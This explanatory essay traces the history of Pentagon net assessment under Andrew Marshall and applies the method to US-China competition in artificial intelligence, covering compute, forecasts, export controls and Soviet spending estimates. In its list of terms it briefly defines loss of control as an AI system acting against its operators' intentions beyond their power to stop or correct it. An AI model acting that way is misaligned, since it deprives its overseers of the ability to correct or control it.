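# Net assessment and long-term competition in artificial intelligence

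## What net assessment is and how the Pentagon came to do it

Net assessment is a long-range comparison of two or more competitors, including one's own side, meant to show where each is strong, weak or inefficient. US government analysts developed it during the Cold War to compare American and Soviet military power. For most of its history, one small Pentagon unit, the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), did the work under one director, Andrew Marshall. The competition in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly between the United States and China, looks like a natural subject for net assessment because it will probably run for decades and neither country can tell how well it is doing without looking at the other. But AI may also endanger whoever leads in it, and Marshall did not design his method with that kind of danger in mind.

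In a memorandum of April 1973, Marshall described a net assessment as a "careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. He wanted the comparison to go well beyond hardware and include training, supply, doctrine (how a force intends to fight), and each side's habits in designing and buying equipment. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010), which draws on declassified papers and interviews with the office's staff, describes the approach as comparative, diagnostic and forward-looking. An assessor studies both sides together, diagnoses how the competition stands, where it is heading and why, and leaves the choice of policy to others. Assessments typically cover a period of twenty to twenty-five years.

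Marshall framed the diagnostic part as four questions. Does the United States have a problem? How big is it? Is it getting better or worse? What are the underlying causes? He thought large bureaucracies tended to lose sight of such broad questions, and that the people around the president had a duty to keep asking them.

Skypek writes that net assessors treat dealings between states as inherently competitive rather than cooperative. This assumption is easier to accept for tank divisions in Central Europe than for AI, where one accident could hurt both countries.

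### One bomber force, four kinds of analysis

*Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) compares the "net" in the term to the one in "net profit". Just as a business subtracts its costs from its revenue to see what it has earned, an assessor sets the actions of Red (the rival) against those of Blue (one's own side) to arrive at an overall result. Governments need this work because intelligence agencies study Red, the armed services know Blue, and each guards its information.

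Bracken's example is the Soviet bomber force of the 1950s. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Pentagon, overestimated its threat because they did not know that the Bison and Bear bombers had unreliable engines. Few could have crossed the Arctic to the United States without engine failure. A handful of intelligence officials knew this, but secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND. The Pentagon officials who read RAND's studies had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Bracken gives no failure rates, so the example does not show how large the error was.

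Suppose four offices had studied those bombers using the engine reports. An intelligence estimate would have covered only the Soviet side: how many aircraft there were, how far they could fly and how often the engines failed. A systems analyst, working in the quantitative style that Robert McNamara favoured as secretary of defense in the 1960s, would have started with a fixed task, such as shooting down nine bombers in ten, and worked out which mix of fighters and missiles could do it at the lowest cost. War planners would have decided which airfields to strike, with which weapons and in what order.

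A net assessor would have considered the engine reports alongside American air defences, American war plans and what leaders on each side believed about Soviet bombers. The assessor might have found that the United States had a smaller problem than it thought, that better engines or a switch to missiles could enlarge the problem within several years, and that Washington was meanwhile more cautious than it needed to be. Such a finding would not settle what a secretary of defense should buy, but it would change his view of what the purchases were for.

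Net assessment is hardest to distinguish from systems analysis, since net assessors also count weapons and compare costs. The two differ mostly in how well defined the problem is at the start. Systems analysts try to optimise, which, as Bracken points out, requires a well-structured question, and most subjects that net assessors take up do not begin with one. Marshall also believed that systems analysis reduced complicated matters to purely quantitative terms. He wanted to add a form of analysis that looked at the whole competition, without abolishing systems analysis or any other existing form.

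The method is looser than the definition suggests. Skypek, following Eliot Cohen, who had been a military assistant in the office, names four pillars: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. Trends are long runs of data on things like defence spending and weapons purchases, in which a rise too small to notice in any one year adds up over ten. Doctrine matters because armies with similar equipment can fight very differently. Marshall's usual example was 1940, when Germany quickly beat French and British forces that were its equal in men and equipment. An asymmetry is a lasting difference between competitors in resources, geography, organisation or habits that may favour one of them. Scenarios are plausible futures in which analysts test their hypotheses, often through a war game with a Red team, a Blue team and a control team that referees. One purpose of playing Red is to guard against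 mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that a rival sees the world as you do.

An assessment may be geographical, covering the balance in one region such as Central Europe, or functional, covering one kind of force such as nuclear weapons. The assessor otherwise has a great deal of freedom. Skypek says that the pillars can come in any order, that analysts choose their own measures, and that there are no textbooks, so people learn mainly by apprenticeship. This freedom makes the method adaptable, which is one reason to think it could work on AI. It also means that two competent assessors can apply the method to the same rivalry and reach different conclusions.

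### From the White House to the Pentagon

The United States government had been comparing American and Soviet forces for twenty years before Marshall's office opened. In January 1953 a small interagency group under the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, began producing yearly evaluations that set the two countries' nuclear forces against each other and described the war that would result. The group became the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. After reading its report of January 1956, President Eisenhower wrote in his diary that about 65 percent of the American population would need medical care, and that most of them would have no chance of getting it. The studies covered only nuclear war and looked at most two years ahead. McNamara thought they duplicated work done elsewhere and were a poor basis for planning, and he had the Johnson administration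 disband the group after its 1964 report.

Marshall came to the subject from RAND, where he had worked since 1949. In a 1966 paper there, he argued that a country's military power means something only in relation to that of another country or alliance. He extended this idea in a 1972 RAND paper on long-term competition with the Soviets, treating the arms rivalry as a contest that would last many years and in which the side that used its resources more efficiently would gain. He urged American planners to look for areas where they had a lasting advantage.

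By then President Nixon had grown dissatisfied with what the intelligence agencies were telling him about Soviet forces. In a March 1971 review, James Schlesinger blamed much of the trouble on how the agencies were organized. In November Nixon created a Net Assessment Group on the NSC staff, and Marshall became its head. He did not expect to stay long. According to Carafano (2013), in *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains*, Marshall took an apartment at the Watergate and rented the furniture.

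For more than a year the group could not get a national assessment started. The background papers for Henry Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), from his files as Nixon's national security adviser, include a chronology of the delay. On 1 August 1972 Marshall's group proposed comparing the efficiency and effectiveness of the American and Soviet military establishments. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, objected to doing this in an interdepartmental group and without a well-understood method. In October Kissinger agreed to begin with a study of what net assessment was, but wanted to wait until after the election. A meeting scheduled for late November did not take place, and the proposal came back unsigned.

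On 7 March 1973 Marshall gave Kissinger five options, one of which was to give up. He recommended approaching Elliot Richardson, Laird's successor, about a single trial study. He wrote that an interdepartmental group on how to do net assessment was unlikely to produce much of value, and that the point of convening one was to get the major departments involved. Three weeks later, in *National Security Study Memorandum 178*, Kissinger (1973) ordered such a group, with Marshall as chair. He asked the State Department, the Defense Department and the director of central intelligence for a paper by 15 May that would define the process and its range of topics, discuss methods, and settle who reported to whom. The founding definition of net assessment therefore came from a committee whose own chairman saw it mainly as a way to involve the departments, which may be part of why the definition has stayed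 so loose.

The committee's paper named diagnosis as the main purpose of net assessment. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, dissented because he thought the concept was ill-defined and did not want civilians making military assessments. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, largely supported the paper but also wanted a clearer statement of the mission. Nixon approved the plan over Moorer's objection. That summer, Kissinger set up a permanent Net Assessment Standing Committee under an NSC chairman in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. Requests for assessments were to go out as formal study memoranda.

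The work moved to the Pentagon within months. Schlesinger, a friend of Marshall's from RAND, became secretary of defense, and he and Kissinger agreed that Marshall should do the work there. The department already had a post of director of net assessment, created by a directive of December 1971, and a separate technical office that compared American and Soviet equipment. In March 1973 Marshall judged that the effort serving Laird had never really produced anything, while lower-level offices had produced studies of mixed quality. He believed that net assessment would survive the department's internal rivalries only if it sat in the secretary's immediate office, and Schlesinger put it there. The first assessment there compared the American and Soviet armies.

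Skypek dates Andrew Marshall's start as director of the Office of Net Assessment to 18 October 1973, while the Department of Defense's historical office (2026) gives 16 November in its list of key officials. He held the job until 5 January 2015, a little over 41 years. Andrew May ran the office for four months as acting director, and James Baker, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, then led it from May 2015 to March 2025. Ashton Carter, the secretary who appointed Baker, wanted assessments of near-term threats as well as the long-term studies the office was known for.

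The office was always tiny. In CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there, counted about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, much of which paid outside researchers. Marshall's staff sent their findings straight to the department's leaders so that nobody in between could block or soften them. Formally, the director answered at times to the secretary and at times to the under secretary for policy, and a reorganisation in 1999 put the office under the National Defense University. A Missouri State University thesis, *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, concludes that the office's influence rose and fell with the director's relationship to each secretary. That seems right, and it left the office exposed, because it had no constituency outside the secretary's suite and needed each secretary's support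 to survive. In 2013, Carafano was already protesting against a plan to cut its funding.

### The closure of 2025 and the partial return

In February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to ask whether the Pentagon still needed the Office of Net Assessment. Grassley suspected financial waste and doubted that its staff were doing their job. He asked for information on the net assessments they had produced since 2007 and on ten years of contracts.

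Hegseth ordered the office's "disestablishment" on 13 March. Under his memo, as described in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, civilian staff would move to other jobs in the department, military staff would return to their services, and contracting officials would end all of the office's contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. In a short public explanation quoted in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025), the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the decision would focus resources on the most pressing challenges while keeping the department accountable and efficient.

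The order quickly drew objections. *Eliminating the Pentagon’s think tank is a senseless mistake* (2025), an opinion column in The Hill, called it an act of self-harm driven by a vendetta. In Singapore, RSIS's *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) warned that the Pentagon would drift toward short-term priorities, understand Chinese strategy less well and run a higher risk of miscalculation. A commentary from Tokyo by the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2025) went furthest, forecasting that the United States would gradually cease to be a superpower if nobody re-established the office within four years. Krepinevich made the most specific case in the CNAS article, arguing that independence allowed the office's analysts to watch China's military ambitions in the 1990s, when few others in Washington were doing so.

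The two sides were partly arguing about different periods. Grassley wanted to know what the office had produced since 2007. Krepinevich's Chinese example dates from the 1990s, and a good record in that decade does not show whether the money was well spent in the 2010s. But Parnell's statement gave no example of a poor assessment. The objectors' argument about independence is stronger because it does not depend on the office's record. An office that must fit its work to the secretary's current priorities will find it harder to tell him that those priorities are wrong.

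On 24 October 2025 Dan Lamothe, Noah Robertson and Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. The reference entry *Office of Net Assessment* adds that its budget was cut. Yet in June 2026 the Department of Defense's official list still showed the director's post as disestablished, with nobody after Baker. These accounts can both be right. The same list ends its entry for the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties chief on 16 October 2025, the day a memorandum from Hegseth lowered that post in rank, so a position can drop off the list through demotion alone. Most likely, the office in late 2026 is smaller and at a lower level of the department, and its head no longer has the standing that Marshall and Baker had as principal advisers to the secretary.

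Net assessment no longer depends on the Pentagon's office. Britain's Ministry of Defence set up its own Office for Net Assessment and Challenge in 2022, and Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review brought net assessment into the country's force planning.

### The steps of an assessment, and four terms from AI

Marshall left no official checklist, so the steps below are just one workable order. The first six produce the assessment, the next two check it, and the last two deal with dangers that Cold War net assessment mostly left out.

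1. Choose the competition, the rival and the time horizon.
2. Measure both sides on the same terms.
3. Find the asymmetries and test whether either side can use them, as the Pentagon tried to do with its Competitive Strategies Initiative of 1986.
4. Read the rival as a set of organisations with habits and internal quarrels, instead of as a single calculating mind.
5. Judge how the balance will look once both sides have the technology.
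6. Write the diagnosis and get it to someone who will use it.
7. Score earlier judgments against what happened, the office's successes and failures included.
8. Guard against threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports, and against claims that no evidence could test.
9. Look for dangers that do not come from the rival.
10. Add the shared dangers, those that can fall on all competitors whichever of them leads.

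Applying these steps to AI requires four terms. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers need to train and run such models. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Writers define it so differently that a forecast of who will reach it first means little without the forecaster's definition. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

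## Choosing the competition, the rival and the time horizon

Before measuring anything, an assessor has to decide who is competing with whom, over what, and for how long. Marshall settled most of this in one sentence of his 1972 RAND paper, where he called the strategic arms competition with the Soviet Union "for planning purposes, endless". The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* cites the line as evidence that he had a policy agenda, although he admitted that net assessment could not give concrete advice. The criticism is partly fair, because anyone who accepts an endless rivalry as the subject has already accepted a good deal about what to do. In AI, analysts disagree about all three choices, and which country seems to be ahead depends on the choices they make.

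### The Pentagon's rules for a long competition

The fullest written version of the Cold War assumptions comes from a planning programme, not from Marshall's own office. In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, set up the Competitive Strategies Initiative to build Marshall's ideas into the department's routine planning. A competitive strategy sets one's own lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses over several moves. Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, reviewed the programme for the Pentagon and recorded four assumptions behind it:

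- The United States and the Soviet Union are in a long-term competition.
- Military power is only one component of that competition, though a significant one.
- Both sides have limited defence resources.
- The Soviets already think in terms of competitive strategies, and others could.

The guidelines also required planners to name a specific opponent. In Andre's account, the best opponent is reasonably rational and therefore reasonably predictable, and a strategy works best when it draws a response that fits the opponent's own values and habits. All advantages are temporary, and how long one lasts depends on what it is and on how able and willing the opponent is to react. A planner could invest to keep a lead, hold even, compete from weakness, or decline to compete at all. The planning horizon began five years out, when the department's existing programme ended, and ran fifteen to twenty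 years or more into the future.

Naming a rival for the next twenty years is a forecast, even when the choice looks easy. Andre's review is dated 30 November 1990, and the Soviet Union dissolved within thirteen months. The forecast that it would remain the rival failed sooner than most forecasts about weapons do. Planners had repeatedly asked the intelligence agencies for a paper on alternative Soviet futures, but the agencies never produced one.

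Having no rival caused problems too. Mahnken (2020), in *Forging the Tools of 21st Century Great Power Competition*, describes how the Pentagon spent the 1990s preparing for regional opponents such as Iraq and North Korea. The armed services talked a great deal about an information-age revolution in warfare, but they cancelled few of their late Cold War programmes. Mahnken attributes this to the fact that opportunity drove the reform effort and no threat forced hard choices.

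China is the obvious rival in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented labs trying to reach the frontier. The assumption of limited resources also holds, because Chinese labs lack advanced chips and American labs struggle to get enough electricity.

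Predictability is more doubtful, for Washington as much as for Beijing. After years of restricting chip exports, the US government announced in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, could sell its second most powerful AI chip to approved Chinese customers. A planner in Beijing who had assumed steady American policy would have had to redo the plan.

### What the two countries are competing over

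Andre recommended breaking a long competition into subareas, mostly by region, with at least one for technology that belongs to no region. Analysts of AI tend to divide the subject by what the technology is for. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list five contests: innovation, national security, the economy, the global market for AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. Colin Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and his divisions have become a common starting point. Most of the argument about who is ahead concerns the best model, use across the economy, military use, or AGI.

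In a conversation with Christopher Chivvis, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl estimated that the United States led China by months in the best models and by years in chips and computing power. Anthropic gave a similar estimate for models in May 2026. The American lead therefore looks much safer to an assessor who counts inputs than to one who compares finished models.

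Neither China nor the United States clearly leads in using AI across the economy. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares surveys from 2024 and 2025. One put Chinese organisations ahead in using generative AI, another found the two countries about level, and a third gave the United States a large lead per head. China has far more factory robots, while American businesses use cloud computing much more. Which of these two measures an analyst chooses depends on whether they expect AI to matter most in factories or to spread through office software.

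Specialists disagree about which country leads in the military use of AI. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage because the state requires civilian industry and the armed forces to work together. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disagrees in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. In forthcoming research, he finds China well behind the United States in how efficiently the military and industry share technologies, facilities and personnel. Both claims concern how easily commercial technology reaches an army, so they don't settle which army would use AI better in a war.

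The race to AGI is the hardest competition to assess. If AGI is the next step after today's best models, the United States leads, and its stock of chips matters more than its models' lead of a few months. But David Edelman, a former White House technology official, argues in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) that no announcement will mark AGI's arrival, and that some form of it may already exist. Without an agreed marker, nobody can say who reached it first. Kyle Chan of Brookings adds in the same discussion that AGI is not the overriding goal for most Chinese developers. If so, the United States could reach AGI first without having beaten most Chinese developers at their main goal.

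### The dispute over one decisive race

The US government has mostly treated AI competition as a single race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens, as Lawfare quotes it, by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the reasoning behind that language to three ideas that spread through Washington after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Someone who accepts all three will care about very little except who is ahead when AGI arrives.

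Anthropic gives the most developed version of this case. It argues that more compute lets a lab run more experiments, which produce better algorithms. Better models then do some of the research for their successors, so a lead in chips grows into a lead in everything that depends on AI. Anthropic also expects a government to be able to field a new military capability in weeks instead of years. It therefore ranks model intelligence above adoption at home, distribution abroad and political resilience, and urges Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months while it can.

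Yet Anthropic also concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that China could make up for less intelligent models by adopting AI faster. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, more bluntly calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for anyone else.

Kahl makes the opposing case in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He argues that the competition is splitting into several domains, including models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. The United States might keep selling the most advanced services while China spreads cheaper models around the world and builds AI into its machines. Kahl calls this outcome asymmetric bipolarity and considers it more plausible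 than a decisive victory for either country.

Ding's objection is about speed. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarised in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), uses the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan to argue that countries gain lasting power less from inventing a technology than from its diffusion, or spread into ordinary use. Ding says he found long timelines for more than ten general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through weapons.

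He also accuses Anthropic of moving its dates, because its chief executive wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper is about 2028. But the paper describes a 2028 in which such systems have already arrived, which is compatible with the earlier forecast.

Neither side's evidence fully addresses the other's main claim. Kahl shows that leads do not carry over now, but Anthropic argues that they will once AI speeds up research in chips, materials and weapons. Ding's historical cases all involve technologies that could not help to improve or install themselves. He answers this with one small but suggestive example, an OpenAI project in which AI wrote all the code and three engineers still had to spend their Fridays, for a time, cleaning up after it. Ding points out that Anthropic supports its "weeks, not years" claim with a discussion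 of weapons development in Ukraine, and he cites evidence that reports of AI in drones there have been exaggerated. Anthropic also sells frontier models and is asking the government to restrict its Chinese competitors.

Andre's guidelines treat all advantages as temporary, which would rule out a decisive race. The case for such a race therefore needs an exception, and the only mechanism anyone has offered is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems until rivals can no longer catch the leader. Some sceptics accept this. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the view of AI as a normal technology, but only until a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. It therefore seems sensible to describe the competition mainly as several overlapping contests and to keep the decisive race as a scenario, with its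 own signs to watch for.

### Whether the competitors are states or companies

Kahl notes that people in Silicon Valley usually think of the AI race as one among OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others, while people in Washington think of it as one between two countries. The companies are large enough to count as competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* reports that private firms remain central to innovation even in China, where the state supports them with capital, subsidised compute, infrastructure and diplomatic backing.

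JPMorganChase nonetheless describes AI as fundamentally a two-country race and expects companies' success to track their countries' fortunes. Governments do control things that no company can supply for itself, such as export licences, much of the permitting for power plants, and armies. But companies in each country also have interests in the other. Perplexity, an American AI start-up, offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. CSIS reports that the U.S.-China Commission, which advises Congress, counts 286 Chinese companies on American stock exchanges. Marshall's staff could separate Red from Blue fairly cleanly because no large American firm relied on Soviet technology for work such as customer service.

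Blue also includes more than the United States. The American lead in compute depends on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and those countries' governments may not share Washington's goals. Andre wanted planners to work out the goals of third parties, including allies. Edelman reports great anxiety among Europeans about depending on American AI companies that could one day cut them off.

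Companies might be easier to assess than states. The Pentagon's analysts had borrowed from business from the start, and *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) identified a school that applied business planning to the arms rivalry. Andre concluded that most of the tools did not transfer, because a business has relatively few options and can measure itself by growth and profit, and neither is true of a military competition. An AI company is a business, so tools that were of little use to the Pentagon for assessing the Soviet army might be more useful for assessing OpenAI or Alibaba.

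The right choice depends on who will use the assessment. A secretary of defense deciding what to buy can treat the two states as the competitors, provided the assessor does not assume that companies will do what their governments want. An official who wants to know why developers rush their testing needs to look at the companies. Anthropic warns that close competition with Chinese labs will push firms to release models without prudent safety measures. But Chan describes a race among the American labs, which a longer lead over China would not slow.

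### A twenty-year method and a six-month technology

Andre's planners looked beyond the next five years because existing programmes had largely fixed that period. Starting from December 2026, the same approach would cover the years from the end of 2031 into the 2040s. Much of the AI debate is about earlier dates.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects superintelligence the same year. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. These dates differ partly because they are not all for the same event. But Erdil also gives about a 20 percent chance to AI that surpasses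 every human expert before 2029, so even the most cautious of the three forecasters gives planners reason to consider the next five years.

The models change even faster. In November 2025 Kahl put the best Chinese models perhaps six months behind the American ones, and said that a year or two earlier he would have put the gap at one or two years. At that pace, a ranking is out of date before most governments can finish a strategy based on it.

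Andre proposed four layers of planning, each reviewed at its own interval. The Pentagon never put the full scheme into practice. Its task forces worked mainly in the third layer, with no strategic plan above them. The right-hand column below shows one way to apply the layers to AI.

| Layer | Review interval | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of the competitive environment | About every 8 years, or once per administration | Power supply, chip factories, institutions, forecasts of AGI |
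| High-level strategic plan | About every 4 years | Which contests to enter and which to leave alone |
| Strategy for each subarea | Every 1 to 2 years | Chip exports, military adoption, industrial use |
| Implementing actions | At least once a year | Export licences, purchases, responses to new models |

The order of the layers still makes sense for AI, but the interval between surveys at the top layer is too long. After a survey in December 2026, the next would come in late 2034, and by then both Kokotajlo's date and Patel's will have proved right or wrong. It would be better to repeat the survey whenever strong evidence appears for or against recursive self-improvement, rather than at a fixed interval.

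A twenty-year view remains useful for things that change slowly, such as the electricity supply. New American power plants face long waits to connect to the grid, and Edelman thinks supply will be a serious problem both over the next 18 months and five to ten years from now. Chip-making also changes slowly. Beijing began its large investment programmes years before the US export controls, but according to Anthropic, Chinese chipmakers still cannot produce advanced chips in enough quantity or quality to challenge the American lead, partly because they lack extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. Institutions may be the slowest to change, if Ding is right about how long armies took to adopt electricity.

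Model capabilities are at the other extreme. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) contrasts them with chips: "Chips can be counted and stopped; model capabilities diffuse". A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them. Other developers can also copy some of a model's abilities by training a cheaper model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it leaves almost no trace.

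The slow variables still matter even if the shortest forecasts are right. Erdil describes the feared explosion as AI systems learning to use a fixed pool of compute far better. The size of each country's pool in 2028 depends heavily on which chip factories and power stations are already under construction. The institutions Ding writes about would matter less on such a short timeline, because they would have little time to adapt.

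The choice of horizon can also reverse the verdict on a policy. American export controls are slowing Chinese labs now, as Chan accepts, but he adds that in the longer run they give Beijing a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, this drawback matters more relative to the benefit of a short delay. Anthropic replies that little evidence suggests China's efforts will challenge American and allied leadership in chips. Both positions can be right for different years. Andre found that planners usually thought through their own first move well but had much more trouble with the opponent's reply and their answer to it. China's reply to the chip controls may not arrive until the 2030s, so an assessor would do well to judge the policy separately for 2028 and 2040.

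## Measuring both sides on the same terms

After choosing a rival and a time horizon, an assessor can start comparing the two sides by counting what each one has, such as ships, money or chips. This comparison is less objective than it looks, because rivals rarely own the same things. Somebody has to decide how many missile ships equal an aircraft carrier, and that decision can affect the result more than the counting does.

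### What the Navy counted in 1974

Rear Admiral Harry Train prepared a comparison of the American and Soviet navies, and Marshall responded on 7 February 1974 with nine pages of criticism, *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment*. Marshall accepted Train's main message but called the measures "rather crude" and warned that anyone with a moderate grasp of the subject could partly discredit them.

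Train's charts of offensive strength counted one American carrier as equal to one Soviet missile ship, or even to one Badger bomber carrying an anti-ship missile. They left out submarines armed with torpedoes. They also showed the balance reversing dramatically once the US Navy deployed Harpoon, a new anti-ship missile. Marshall asked why the Navy hadn't done this before if it was that easy, and whether the Soviets would let it happen without responding.

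He suggested plotting how many tons of ordnance each fleet's ships and aircraft could deliver at each distance. A missile ship's curve would drop suddenly at the missile's maximum range. A carrier's would slope down more gently, because an aircraft can fly farther by carrying less. He wasn't sure this would work either, and thought the two navies might be too different for any simple measure.

The charts also showed only relative trends. A fleet that went from four times its rival's size to twice its size would appear to be in steep decline, even though it was still twice as big. Marshall agreed that the American navy had shrunk relative to the Soviet one, but saw little evidence that the Soviets had reached parity. He also doubted that parity was the right test. The United States had to defend sea lanes and project power ashore, while the Soviets had the easier job of interfering with those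 missions. Ship counts also left out the Air Force fighters based in Iceland and Norway, which could shoot down Soviet bombers before they reached the fleet.

Marshall did use a simple count on one point. Train had written that the Soviets could outbuild the United States. Marshall replied that from 1968 to 1972, a hard period for the US Navy, American production of warships and auxiliaries came to 1,513,000 tons against 511,000 for the Soviets. Tonnage is a reasonable measure here because the claim was about shipbuilding, though it is a poor guide to fighting power, since one carrier outweighs many missile boats.

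### The dispute over the Soviet defence burden

A budget puts tanks, submarines and soldiers' pay on one scale, but nobody in Washington had a usable one for the Soviet Union, because Moscow published too little data and much of it was flawed. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, the agency's analysts built their own Soviet national accounts from the 1950s onward, using data they found in statistical handbooks, economic journals and newspapers.

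For defence, the analysts listed the forces and activities they could identify in a given year and priced them in both dollars and rubles. When they had an item's price in only one currency, they converted it using a ratio meant to reflect how efficiently each country produced that kind of item. A mistake in the list or the ratios therefore affected both totals.

In September 1975 Marshall sent Congress's Joint Economic Committee a critique of these estimates (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1975). He separated two questions that people often mixed up. The first is *burden*, or how much strain defence puts on a society. Economists usually express it as defence spending as a share of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and both figures have to be in the country's own prices. The second is *sizing*, or how large one country's effort is compared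 with another's, which requires a common unit such as the dollar.

Marshall thought the Soviet defence effort had exceeded the American one in every year since 1971, and by at least 20 percent in 1974. He disagreed sharply with the CIA about the burden on the Soviet economy. Past CIA studies had put Soviet defence at 6 to 8 percent of GNP, but he thought 10 to 20 percent much more likely, and said the range was wide because no one could be sure of much.

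His objections were mostly about costs that Soviet prices hid:

- New intelligence suggested that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than the CIA had assumed, so each weapon cost more rubles than the conversion ratios implied.
- Officials set Soviet prices, and those prices didn't reflect what resources could have produced elsewhere. Conscripts, for instance, earned almost nothing. The CIA had already corrected for their pay, but Marshall believed that similar distortions ran through the whole system.
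- Factories that made both military and civilian goods reportedly divided their overheads according to labour costs. Military production used more machinery and less labour, so civilian goods carried some of its costs.
- The military took the best scientists and materials, and wages only partly reflected the difference in quality.
- Other parts of society paid for some defence work. An estimated 75,000 to 100,000 instructors gave young people military training before they were called up, with money from membership dues, lotteries and the education ministry.

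Marshall also thought that a share of GNP, however accurate, was too narrow a measure. How long the Soviets could keep competing depended on how their leaders saw the cost, and on ideology and bureaucratic politics, which American analysts knew little about.

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending, mostly because it had concluded that Soviet weapons cost more to make, not because it had found more of them. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* later put spending for 1967 to 1977 at 11 to 12 percent of GNP under roughly the American budget definition of defence, and 12 to 13 percent under a broader Soviet one. For the 1980s the intelligence agencies settled on 15 to 17 percent, which the Pentagon printed in *Soviet Military Power 1990* (1990).

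A rival that bears a higher burden for the same weapons is no stronger today and will find it harder to keep up. American politicians may have drawn the opposite conclusion. A news story from January 1988, *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, cites scholars writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They believed that the CIA's estimates of the late 1970s had helped President Reagan get his military build-up through Congress by suggesting a far greater Soviet effort. If they were right, Congress took a higher estimate of the Soviet burden to mean that the Soviet military was larger.

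Marshall returned to the subject on 2 August 1988, in a memorandum to the secretary of defense titled *Estimates of Soviet GNP and Military Burden*. By then the dispute had extended to the size of the Soviet economy. Critics thought the CIA had overestimated the economy as well as underestimated the defence effort. If, for example, an analyst estimates defence spending of 15 and output of 100 when the true figures are 18 and 60, the estimated burden is 15 percent of output and the true burden is 30 percent.

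| | Output of 100 | Output of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending of 15 | 15% | 25% |
| Spending of 18 | 18% | 30% |

Correcting only the spending adds three percentage points to the burden, correcting only the output adds ten, and correcting both doubles it. An agency could count every tank properly, get the spending nearly right, and still miss half of the burden because it overestimated how much bread, housing and machinery the economy produced.

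The Soviet government changed its figure for military spending in 1989. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* reports that in March the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, was still claiming that the military took 3 percent of GNP. On 30 May Mikhail Gorbachev admitted that it took 9 percent. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency still estimated 15 to 17 percent. The Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that had long warned of Soviet strength, put the share at 23 to 25 percent. SIPRI's contributors had estimated 10 to 15 percent in 1988.

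The CIA's old estimate of 6 to 8 percent and Yazov's 3 percent look plainly wrong. Even Gorbachev's figure, which he had every reason to keep low, was above that CIA range, and the agency's later estimates fell within the range Marshall gave in 1975. So Marshall was right about the direction of the CIA's error and probably about its rough size. That doesn't establish the much higher figures some critics came to prefer.

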